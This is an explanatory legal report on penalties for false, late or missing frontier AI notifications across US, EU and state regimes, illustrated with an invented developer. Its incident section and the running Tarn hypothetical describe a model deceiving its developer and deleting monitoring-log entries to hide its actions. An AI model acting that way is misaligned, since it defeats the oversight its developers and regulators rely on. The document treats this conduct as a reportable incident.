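# Penalties for False, Late or Missing Frontier AI Notifications

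## What must frontier AI developers report, and how can a report fail?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, the US federal government, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each passed rules that require these companies to report what they train, how they test it and what goes wrong. A *notification* is any report, document or statement about a frontier model that a law requires the developer to send to a government or publish. *Misreporting* means that a notification is false, late or missing.

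Governments want notifications because they don't know what developers are training. When the US Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024, it estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded its threshold (Federal Register, 2024). It had sent a mandatory survey to the likely candidates more than seven months earlier. The range is wide for such a small industry, though this may partly be to protect confidential answers. The department wanted to know which models military suppliers could rely on, how well companies guarded them, and what dangerous abilities the companies' own tests had found.

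California's legislators gave a more general reason in the opening findings of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. They observed that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. They also wanted serious incidents reported promptly so that public authorities could respond.

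### Which developers the laws cover

All of these regimes set their main threshold by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same threshold and counting method.

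The EU threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities", which makes it a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The provider (the EU's word for the developer) may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may also designate models on other criteria.

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed in October 2023, also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, but set a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also covered the owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about twelve days to reach 10^26 operations.

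The three states add a revenue test. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents and publish a basic transparency report, but the million-dollar penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large ones. A well-funded startup with little revenue could therefore be required to file a report but face no such penalty for withholding it.

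### Duties and deadlines

The federal duties no longer exist. President Trump rescinded the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, and the order he signed in June 2026 sets up only voluntary oversight of advanced models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The 2026 order gives the government a limited look at models before release and explicitly rules out licensing, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

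In Europe, reporting commitments come from a statute and a voluntary code. The statute requires providers to give notice of a model above the threshold (European Commission, *Article 52*) and to report serious incidents (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). Providers must also draw up technical documentation, which the European Commission explains they hand over on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. Companies that sign the Code of Practice take on more detailed commitments. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) calls a safety report on each new model the most notable of these, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) sets out the Code's timetable for reporting incidents. Providers may instead show compliance in some other way, and the Commission's enforcement powers begin on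 August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final amendment to the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes as largely modeled on the other two. Most of the Illinois law also takes effect on January 1, 2027.

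| Regime | What the developer must report | To whom | By when | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order (rescinded) | Training plans; security of training and of model weights; safety test results; large computing clusters | Federal government, through the Commerce Department | "On an ongoing basis" | Federal Register |
| Proposed rule under that order | Training runs and clusters above the threshold, including plans for the next six months | Commerce Department | April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15; answers to follow-up questions within 30 days | Federal Register |
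| EU AI Act | Notice that a model meets the compute threshold | European Commission | Without delay, and within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of its becoming known that the model will meet it | European Commission |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities | On request | European Commission |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents and possible remedies | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | artificialintelligenceact.eu |
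| EU Code of Practice (signatories) | Safety and Security Model Report | AI Office | Before placing the model on the market | ALLAI |
| EU Code of Practice (signatories) | Serious incidents | Relevant authorities | 2 to 15 days, by severity; updates every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days after resolution | Future of Life Institute |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier AI framework (the developer's own safety rules) | Public | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | AGORA |
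| California, SB 53 | Transparency report on each new model | Public | Before or at deployment | AGORA |
| California, SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | AGORA |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in emergencies | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | AGORA |
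| New York, RAISE Act | Framework, transparency report and internal-use summaries | Public; summaries to an office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California, but the office must agree to any other schedule for summaries | New York State Senate |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | The same office; an appropriate authority in emergencies | 72 hours from a determination or from a reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is imminent risk | New York State Senate |
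| New York, RAISE Act | Disclosure statement (owners, addresses, contacts) | The same office | Before operating in the state; renewal every two years | New York State Senate |
| Illinois | Critical safety incidents | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; an appropriate authority in emergencies | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is imminent risk | Illinois General Assembly |
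| Illinois | Disclosure statement | Emergency management agency | From January 1, 2027; yearly renewal | Illinois General Assembly |
| Illinois | Framework and independent audit | Public; audit report also to the agency and the Attorney General | From January 1, 2028; audit yearly, with publication within 30 days of receipt | Illinois General Assembly |

How long a developer has to report depends on when the deadline starts running, which differs by state. California counts from the day the developer discovers the incident. New York counts from a determination that an incident has occurred "or" from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe one has, and the wording leaves unclear which date governs if the two are weeks apart. Illinois kept only the reasonable-belief test, which is harder to game because a company cannot delay the deadline by delaying a formal finding.

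The EU's two-week notification period can run out before training begins. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory notes, explains that companies allocate computing power to a training run in advance, so they can know beforehand that a model will cross the threshold. For serious incidents, the Act sets no fixed number of days. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* points out that the Commission's draft guidance on incident reporting covers only the separate regime for high-risk AI systems, so it doesn't supply a deadline either. When a provider outside the Code reports a serious incident, it is therefore open to dispute whether the report is late.

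The states also define narrowly what a developer must report as an incident. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is one of these:

- tampering with a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its output), or access to or theft of them without authorization, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning broadly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
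- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- deception by a model against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois have the same list of reportable incidents. Theft of a model's weights is not reportable by itself if nobody is hurt. Deception by a model is the only incident on the list that requires no injury or damage, and there may be no evidence of it outside the company.

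### False, late and missing notifications

Tarn is an invented developer whose engineers use its newest model for their own work. On March 2 they discover that the model has been deleting entries from the monitoring logs to hide its actions, and that this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Under SB 53, Tarn has until March 17 to report.

The notification is late if Tarn's lawyers argue over the wording for weeks and file on April 20. It is missing if the engineers repair the logs and nobody files anything. It is false if Tarn files on March 10 but writes that the deletions happened on one afternoon, when its staff know they went on for nine weeks.

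These failures differ in what an outsider needs to notice them. A calendar is nearly enough to spot a late quarterly summary, although California lets the developer choose a different schedule. Late incident reports are harder to spot because the 15 days run from the date of discovery. SB 53 requires the state's reporting form to include the date of the incident but does not mention the date of discovery. An official who receives Tarn's report in April can see that it concerns events in the winter, but must also learn what the engineers knew on March 2 to know that it is late.

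An official can't detect a missing incident report by checking the calendar. Only someone who knows about the incident can tell that a report is due, and in Tarn's case that means its own staff. The same problem arises when a company trains a model in Europe and doesn't notify the Commission, which may still designate the model, but only once it "becomes aware" of it. Missing regular filings are easier to detect, because an official with a list of large developers can see who hasn't filed this quarter. New York and Illinois will have such a list, because both laws require the state to publish the names of developers that have filed disclosure statements.

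A false report is the hardest failure to spot from outside because it can arrive on time with every field filled in. Finding the error requires the logs, the test results or access to the model, and the skill to interpret them. Redactions can make this harder. Developers may lawfully remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, though California requires them to keep the unredacted version for five years.

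The legal meaning of "false" is also narrower than the everyday one. SB 53 prohibits a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or its management and, for large developers, about compliance with their own framework. It exempts a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless error is not exempt.

Some reports are incomplete rather than missing or false, such as a transparency report that leaves out the required summary of risk assessments. California's penalty clause applies to failure to publish or transmit a "compliant" document, so a seriously incomplete report can count as a missing one.

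### Fines, penalties and caps

These duties are backed by different types of sanction, and the type determines who must prove what. A *criminal fine* follows a conviction, for which prosecutors must prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt. The same offence may carry prison for individuals. A *civil penalty* is money that a court orders a firm to pay the state for breaking a law, without a conviction and usually on a lower standard of proof. The main penalties in the three state laws are civil penalties, and each state's Attorney General must go to court to obtain them.

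A regulator can impose an *administrative fine* without first suing, and the firm may then challenge it in court. The Commission's fines under the AI Act work this way. So does a minor sanction in New York and Illinois, a daily charge for failing to file a disclosure statement, which officials may levy after a hearing. Both statutes call this charge a "civil penalty", so the label does not always indicate the procedure.

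A *per-violation cap* is a fixed limit on the penalty for each breach, whatever the size of the firm. California's is $1 million. The maximum total penalty therefore depends on how a court counts violations. If Tarn hides its incident and also leaves it out of the next quarterly summary, a court might find one breach or two. A *turnover-based fine*, which the EU uses, is capped at a percentage of the firm's worldwide annual revenue. A 1% cap would be $1 million for a firm with $100 million in revenue and $500 million for a firm with $50 billion.

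### Reporting failures and unsafe conduct

All of these sanctions can punish a developer for failing to report, separately from any conduct the report might reveal. Tarn violates SB 53 by not reporting the incident, even if the deletion of the logs harmed no one. If it had reported on time and followed its own framework, it would not have violated SB 53, however alarming the incident. Any liability for actual harm would come from other laws, which SB 53 does not change.

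The regimes differ in how far they separate reporting rules from conduct rules. The reporting section of the 2023 order required developers to report information but set no safety standard for their models. SB 53 is also mostly about reporting, but it penalizes a large developer that fails to comply with its own published framework, which is a conduct rule even though the company wrote the standard. Article 55 of the EU Act requires developers to evaluate models, reduce systemic risks and maintain cybersecurity as well as report incidents.

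An honest report can therefore create legal risk for the company that files it. Tarn's account of its logs might show that it had ignored its own framework, which would expose it to a second penalty, or give an injured person evidence for a lawsuit. California reduces this risk somewhat by exempting incident reports from its public records law, but the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may still send them to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government.

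## What could the US government do to a firm that misreported under the 2023 executive order?

Executive Order 14110 had no penalty of its own. A president can give orders to federal agencies, but only Congress can create a crime or a fine, so President Biden had to rely on an existing statute to enforce the order. He chose the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in September 1950 to help the Truman administration meet the industrial demands of the Korean War, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Later presidents have used it to support work as varied as missile production and deliveries of baby formula.

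In section 4.2 of the order, Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from AI developers and owners of large computing clusters. The authority came from section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which appears in the U.S. Code under the heading *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the president can use this power to obtain information for studies of the country's industrial base. Presidents have delegated the power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses it to send companies compulsory questionnaires.

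### From a survey to contempt of court

The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes its procedure as part 702 of the federal trade regulations. Imagine that Tarn, the invented developer from the previous section, had received a survey about its models in early 2024 and ignored it. The government could have proceeded like this:

1. BIS sends the survey with a deadline, and Tarn must return a "complete and adequate" answer by then. Tarn may ask for more time, usually no more than two weeks, but asking does not stop the clock. A confidentiality agreement with a customer is no excuse.
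2. If Tarn's answer is incomplete, or gives only totals where BIS asked for specifics, BIS may send it back with a new deadline.
3. If Tarn still does not comply, BIS may issue a subpoena, which is a formal legal demand for the same information.
4. If Tarn refuses to obey the subpoena, the government may ask a federal district court to order it to comply.
5. If Tarn disobeys the court, the judge may punish it for contempt.

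The next section of the DPA also lets the president ask a court, without a subpoena first, to enforce compliance as soon as someone has violated the act or is about to.

Prosecution aside, Tarn would risk no money until the last step, contempt of court. Contempt fines can become large because the DPA doesn't limit them and judges can set fines that grow until a company obeys. In 2023 a federal judge fined Twitter $350,000 for producing data under a search warrant three days after a court deadline. The fine began at $50,000 a day and doubled daily. But a company that obeys the judge on time pays only its lawyers, even if it has kept the government waiting for months. The procedure therefore works reasonably well for obtaining information but does little to punish a company for withholding it.

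### The penalty for refusing

Refusing to answer can also be a crime. Under section 705, anyone who "willfully" fails to do what the section or its regulations require faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. BIS gave the same figures in the Federal Register rule that created part 702, *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2015). Congress last raised the maximum fine in 1992, from $1,000 to $10,000, but because of inflation the new maximum is worth less today than $1,000 was in 1950.

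The maximum fine is probably higher than either text suggests. A general statute on criminal fines, 18 U.S.C. 3571, sets default maximums based on how serious the crime is. A court may fine up to the default even when the specific law names a lower figure, unless that law expressly exempts the offense, which section 705 does not do. A crime that carries up to one year in prison is a Class A misdemeanor, for which the default maximum is $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for an organization. A pending House bill would raise the DPA's own maximum to $100,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). For a company, that is less than the general statute already seems to allow.

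Prosecutors would have to prove that the refusal was willful, which in federal criminal law usually means that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. An executive who knows the survey is compulsory and throws it away meets that test. A company would not meet it if its compliance team lost the email or if it honestly underestimated how long the answers would take. Missing the deadline on purpose would technically count, since the regulations require an answer on time, but a prosecutor would probably not take a company to trial over a complete answer that arrived three weeks late.

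### Lying to the government

A developer that answered falsely would commit a more serious crime. Under 18 U.S.C. 1001 it is a felony to lie to the federal government about a matter within its jurisdiction, whether or not the speaker is under oath. Prosecutors must prove three things about the speaker and the statement:

- *Knowledge.* The speaker knew that the statement was false.
- *Willfulness.* The speaker meant to break the law. Since 2014 the Justice Department has accepted that this requires knowing that the lie was unlawful.
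- *Materiality.* The statement was capable of influencing a decision by the agency that received it. The agency doesn't have to have believed it.

Suppose Tarn's tests showed that its model could find and exploit serious software flaws, but Tarn told BIS that the model could not. The false answer would be material because BIS wanted such results to decide whether the defense industry needed more protection. An executive who signed the answer after reading the test report would have lied knowingly. Copying the wrong row of a table by mistake would not be a crime, even though it would misinform the government just as badly.

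The case is harder if the testers knew the truth and nobody told the executive. A company is generally criminally liable for what its employees do on its behalf, but courts disagree about whether prosecutors may combine what different employees knew. BIS surveys typically require a company official to certify that the answers are complete and correct "to the best of the person's knowledge". This gives prosecutors a named person to question, but it also protects an official who honestly did not know of an error, though not one who deliberately avoided finding out.

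Section 1001 covers hiding a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device" as well as making a materially false statement. The concealment provision could apply to some missing reports. Courts require a legal duty to disclose the hidden fact, and a compulsory survey creates one.

An individual convicted under section 1001 faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. An organization faces a fine of up to $500,000 for each crime. A court may instead fine either up to twice the gross gain from the crime, or twice the gross loss it caused to others. This alternative has no fixed ceiling, so in theory it is the only federal fine that could have grown with the size of the developer.

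This higher fine would have been difficult to impose. The 2023 order did not make developers wait for approval, so Tarn could have released its model after an honest report too. The lie might have spared it some awkward questions, but that benefit is hard to value in dollars. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Southern Union* (2012), a jury must find, beyond reasonable doubt, any fact that raises a fine above its ordinary maximum. The judge may also drop the calculation if it would complicate or prolong sentencing too much.

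| Measure | What triggered it | Maximum for an individual | Maximum for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court order to comply | Refusing a subpoena, or violating the DPA | None | None |
| Contempt of court | Disobeying that order | Set by the judge | Set by the judge |
| Prosecution for refusing (50 U.S.C. 4555) | Willful failure to comply | One year in prison; $10,000 in the DPA, $100,000 under the general fines statute | $10,000 in the DPA, $200,000 under the general fines statute |
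| Prosecution for lying (18 U.S.C. 1001) | Knowing, willful and material falsehood | Five years in prison; $250,000, or twice the gain or loss | $500,000, or twice the gain or loss |

The government lacked a civil penalty. If a report came in late through poor planning, or wrong through carelessness, BIS could demand a better one and a judge could order the company to provide it, but neither could fine the company for the original failure. The only stronger option was criminal prosecution, and prosecutors rarely want to bring a criminal case over paperwork.

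### The 2024 survey and the proposed rule

BIS issued its survey to AI developers on January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline in Biden's order. Part 702 had been in force since 2015, so BIS needed no new rule, and the enforcement process from subpoena to contempt applied from the first day.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule in the Federal Register that would have replaced this single survey with a standing duty to report. Developers would have had to notify BIS every quarter without being asked, then answer its questions. They would have had 14 days to correct an incomplete answer, and another 14 if the correction was also incomplete, with no limit on the number of rounds. Requests for clarification would have had to be answered within seven days. A company that stopped training large models would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop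 filing. BIS estimated that complying with the rule would take 5,000 hours a year across all the new respondents, or about 330 hours each if there were 15.

The proposed text did not add a penalty. BIS planned to insert the text into part 702, where the existing penalty clause covers a person who "receives" a survey or other request for information and fails to answer it. That clause would have covered failure to answer BIS's follow-up questions, but not failure to send the quarterly notification, which a developer had to submit without being asked. To prosecute a company that never notified BIS, prosecutors would have had to rely directly on the DPA, which covers willful failure to do anything that a regulation under section 705 requires.

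BIS could have fixed this with one sentence in the final version. The practical problem was harder to fix, because BIS can subpoena only companies it knows about.

Developers would also have had a technical defense under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which bars the government from penalizing anyone for ignoring a federal questionnaire that lacks a valid control number from the White House budget office. BIS intended to reuse the number it already had for industrial surveys.

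### Whether the DPA allowed mandatory AI reporting

All of these sanctions except the one for lying depended on the DPA authorizing the demand, and critics of the order argued that it did not. They noted that Congress wrote the act to help the government obtain goods and services for national defense. The president may collect information only as "necessary or appropriate" to administer or enforce the act, and, they argued, nothing in it lets the government regulate the safety of commercial software. They also argued that a report every developer must file each quarter, indefinitely, looks more like regulatory supervision than a study of an industry.

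BIS answered that the models were becoming part of the defense industry. Manufacturers were using AI to improve how aircraft and tanks maneuver, how satellites and radar pick up signals, and how quickly security software responds to attacks. On that view, the models' reliability and security were matters of military supply. BIS described the quarterly reports as an "ongoing assessment" of the industry, which brought them closer to the wording of the 2003 amendment.

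The government probably had the better argument about the survey. Congress left the need for information to the president's "discretion", and a one-time questionnaire about computing clusters and the security of model weights is close to what BIS asks other industries. The standing rule was more open to challenge because its list of topics ended with "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models, which could cover almost anything a developer knows. In June 2024 the Supreme Court had also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. No court decided the question, because the order did not last long enough to produce a case.

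Doubt about whether the DPA authorized the reporting demand mattered for enforcement even without a court ruling. A company that openly refused to answer, after its lawyers advised in good faith that the demand was illegal, would have been hard to prosecute because the government must prove willfulness. The government would first have had to sue for compliance and win the argument about the DPA.

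A company that lied would not have had that protection. In *Bryson* (1969) the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a union officer who had filed a false affidavit, and refused to consider whether the government had been entitled to demand it. The Court wrote that the law offers ways to challenge a question, and "lying is not one of them". A developer that disputed the survey was therefore much safer refusing to answer than answering falsely.

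### What happened to the firms that reported

There is no public record of a subpoena, court order, prosecution or fine against any developer over its reports under the order. The comment period on the proposed rule closed on October 11, 2024, and BIS had not issued a final version when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The quarterly reporting duty therefore never took effect, and a violation could have arisen only from the 2024 survey.

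It is hard to tell from this whether the companies answered honestly. BIS treats survey answers as confidential, so outsiders can't compare what the developers told BIS with what the developers knew. An official who willfully discloses the answers without authority faces the same $10,000 fine and one year in prison as a company executive who refuses to provide them. A subpoena might have stayed private if the company complied, though a prosecution would almost certainly have become public.

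The order has been revoked, but under the DPA, the end of an order or regulation does not prevent prosecution for crimes committed while it was in force. The usual time limit for federal crimes is five years, so prosecutors could still charge a company over a false answer to the 2024 survey until some time in 2029. No official has publicly suggested doing so.

### The federal position in December 2026

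No federal law now requires a company to notify the government when it trains or releases a frontier model. The June 2026 order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", directs agencies to develop voluntary frameworks for testing frontier models and developing them securely, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Intel Report* (2026). Agencies will use classified criteria to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". A developer that declines to take part, or joins late, faces no federal penalty for that.

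A developer that lies under a voluntary framework does face a penalty, because section 1001 applies to voluntary statements as well as compulsory ones. The leading case is *Rodgers* (1984), about a man who telephoned the FBI and falsely reported that someone had kidnapped his wife. Although nobody had required him to call, the Supreme Court held that the statute covered him because investigating kidnappings was within the FBI's authority. By the same reasoning, the government could prosecute Tarn for knowingly giving an agency false test results under a voluntary framework, if the results could influence an agency decision, such as whether the model was covered.

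Current federal rules deter lies more than omissions. In *Safavian* (2008), a federal appeals court overturned the concealment convictions of an official who had omitted relevant facts when asking for ethics advice, because no law clearly required him to disclose them. A developer in a voluntary program could make a similar argument if it reported its good test results and left out the bad ones. The argument would fail if the omission made one of its statements false, or if the developer had signed an agreement that required full results. The rules therefore also give a developer with bad results a reason not to volunteer at all.

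The government could still bring back compulsory surveys without new legislation, as long as the DPA remains in force. Most of the act was due to expire on September 30, 2026. An August draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), proposed moving the date to December 11. The stopgap spending act that Congress then passed has a division with the same title (Congressional Record, 2026), and the president signed it on September 2 (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, 2026). The extension appears to have taken effect, because Trump was still using the DPA in late October (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026).

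BIS is also still sending surveys. In November 2026, it and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing organizations on the obstacles to using 3D printing for defense. Newsroom America's report places the survey under the DPA. BIS could survey AI developers under the regulations it used in 2024, and enforce the survey with the same subpoenas and $10,000 fine. The June order would not obviously prevent this. It withholds authority for mandatory licensing and pre-clearance, as Faegre Drinker notes, and a questionnaire is neither.

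If Congress lets the DPA lapse on December 11, the president may still have the power to collect information. The act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. Section 705 grants the power to collect information while the act is in effect and "for a period of two years thereafter", which would run to December 2028. However, the Congressional Research Service does not list section 705 among the four provisions exempt from the expiry date. A developer that received a survey during a lapse could therefore argue that the two-year extension had expired with the rest of the section.

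## How does the EU AI Act punish misreporting?

Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine AI developers, but only those that provide general-purpose AI models. Unlike the American rules of 2024, the article covers careless reports as well as dishonest ones.

### The fine and its ceiling

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, there is no minimum fine, and the maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover (revenue) in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies only to providers with turnover below €500 million.

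Companies could still argue about whose turnover counts, and for which year. Article 101 refers only to the provider's turnover and, unlike the revenue test in the state laws, doesn't mention affiliates. This could matter a great deal for an AI laboratory inside a big corporate group. In competition cases, EU courts use turnover from the year before the decision, not the year before the breach. If they read Article 101 the same way, the ceiling on a fast-growing company's fine would rise while the case lasted.

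The Commission must also find that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently". EU courts have been strict about similar wording in other fields. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data protection case, the Court of Justice held that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules, even if its managers knew nothing about the conduct. In *Schenker* (2013), a cartel case, it held that companies could be fined even though a lawyer had wrongly told them that their conduct was legal. If the courts apply these rulings to the AI Act, a developer will get little help from arguing that its executives didn't know or that its lawyers had advised it in good faith, though both arguments would have been useful against a US prosecutor.

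Only the company pays. Article 101 contains no prison term, and no fine for the executive who signed a false answer.

### Which failures the Commission can fine

Article 101 lists four grounds for a fine. Misreporting can fall under any of them, though some failures fit more neatly than others.

| What the developer did | Ground for the fine |
|---|---|
| Gave late notice, or none, that its model met the compute threshold | Infringing "the relevant provisions" of the Act (probably) |
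| Reported a serious incident late, or not at all | Infringing "the relevant provisions" of the Act |
| Ignored an information request, or gave an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer | Breach of the information rules |
| Refused to let the Commission evaluate its model | Denial of access |
| Disregarded a corrective measure that the Commission had requested | Failure to comply with the measure |

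The table uses "probably" for a missing notice because Article 101 does not specify which provisions are "relevant". A company could argue that only the substantive duties count, such as testing models and reducing risks, since Article 101 lists some procedural duties as separate grounds for fines. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a guide to the Act, considers it "highly plausible" that the duty to give notice is covered too. That seems the better reading, because otherwise a developer could ignore the duty without risking a fine until the Commission found out and asked for the information.

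The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of turnover, and this maximum is the same for every ground, including misleading the Commission. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) wrongly puts the maximum for ignoring an information request or denying access at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. The Act's 1% tier, in Article 99(5), covers misleading replies to national authorities and to notified bodies, the organizations that certify high-risk AI products.

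### One case from start to finish

Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, wants to sell a new model in Europe. On October 1 it reserves enough computing power for 9 × 10^24 operations of initial training and 5 × 10^24 of later training. It now knows the total will pass the EU threshold of 10^25, so it has two weeks from the next working day to notify the Commission. Tarn's lawyers wrongly assume the notice is due on release. Nobody files it, and the model goes on sale in February.

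In March the AI Office sends Tarn a request for information, without first holding the informal "structured dialogue" that the Act allows. *Article 91* of the AI Act requires the request to state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office asks how much computing power went into the model. Tarn's outside lawyers reply that the initial training run took 9 × 10^24 operations. This is true, but it omits the later training, so the model appears to fall below the threshold. Tarn is fully responsible for its lawyers' answer.

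Tarn would have been safer for a while if it had not answered at all. The warning required by Article 91 covers misleading answers, not a failure to answer. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can follow an unanswered request with another, and a company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. Article 101 doesn't require a second request before a fine, so whether a company gets one is up to the Commission.

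In June a former employee sends the AI Office the full training records. The Commission opens proceedings and sends Tarn its preliminary findings that Tarn negligently failed to give notice in October and intentionally misled the Commission in March.

Tarn now has a right to be heard, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. The regulation entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Tarn gets at least 21 days to respond and may ask for more time. Its response must be in writing and no longer than 50 pages plus annexes, and the regulation does not provide for an oral hearing. Tarn may read the documents that the findings mention, with other people's secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and experts can usually see the whole file without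 redactions, but they may not show it to anyone at Tarn.

If Tarn's response persuades the Commission that there are no grounds for a fine, the Commission closes the case with a formal decision. Lying to get that result would be risky for Tarn, because the Commission may reopen a case it closed on the basis of incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

Suppose instead that the Commission fines Tarn. Tarn's worldwide turnover is €2 billion, so the ceiling is €60 million. Article 101 has no formula for the amount, but the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be proportionate and dissuasive. Tarn can argue that nobody was hurt and that its lawyers misunderstood the deadline. The Commission can reply that Tarn sold the model for months before officials knew to ask about its dangers, and that the March letter prolonged the delay.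 The two sides might also disagree about whether two infringements share one €60 million ceiling or have one each, which Article 101 does not settle.

Tarn has two months to challenge the decision before the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, and may later appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges have "unlimited jurisdiction" over the fine, which means they can replace the Commission's figure with their own, including a higher one. Suing does not by itself postpone payment, though in competition cases the Commission usually accepts a bank guarantee until the litigation ends.

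### Daily penalties and time limits

Tarn's fine would probably not grow automatically with each day that it withheld the notice. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment", the EU's term for a charge that builds up until a company complies, but only in the sentence about how to set the amount. It gives no rate or ceiling and doesn't state when the Commission may impose such a payment. The implementing regulation repeats the phrase in its rules on time limits, also without giving a rate.

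The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, by contrast expressly allows periodic payments of up to 5% of a platform's average daily turnover for each day of delay. EU law requires a clear legal basis for any penalty, so the Commission would struggle to charge an AI developer by the day. The phrase in Article 101 may be a drafting leftover. The next sentence is missing a verb, which suggests that nobody checked the paragraph very closely.

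A long delay can increase the fine, since the Commission considers duration when setting it. It also gives the Commission more time to act. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, but if the conduct continues, the five years start only when it stops. For a missing notice, that is presumably the day the developer files it. Each investigative step, such as an information request, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

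A misleading answer is different because the developer sends it on a particular day. The Commission might argue that the infringement continues until the developer corrects the answer, but the regulation doesn't address this.

### Evaluations, corrective measures and removal from the market

The Commission can also test the model itself, which is the most direct way to check a suspicious report of its capabilities. Under Article 92 it may evaluate a model when the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks. The implementing regulation lets it demand access to the source code, the model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, at any level that the provider's own employees have. It may also tell the provider to switch off logging that would record the Commission's tests. Otherwise the developer could see what officials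 asked and prepare its explanations.

An evaluation would not catch every false report. If Tarn claims that its model cannot find serious software flaws, the Commission's experts can test the model. They would learn much less from testing it about whether an incident lasted one afternoon or nine weeks. For that they would need internal records. The Commission can demand these under Article 91, but it relies on the developer to hand over all of them.

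Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its obligations, or reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It may also request that the provider restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. As Christoph explains, a provider can offer commitments during talks with the Commission, and the Commission may make them binding and take no further action. A provider that fails to comply with a requested measure faces the 3% fine.

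Losing access to the European market could easily cost a large developer more than the fine. If Tarn earns a quarter of its €2 billion turnover in the EU, a suspension of just over six weeks would cost it as much in lost revenue as the maximum fine. Recall works less well for models whose weights are public. Tarn could switch off its own service in Europe, but could not retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

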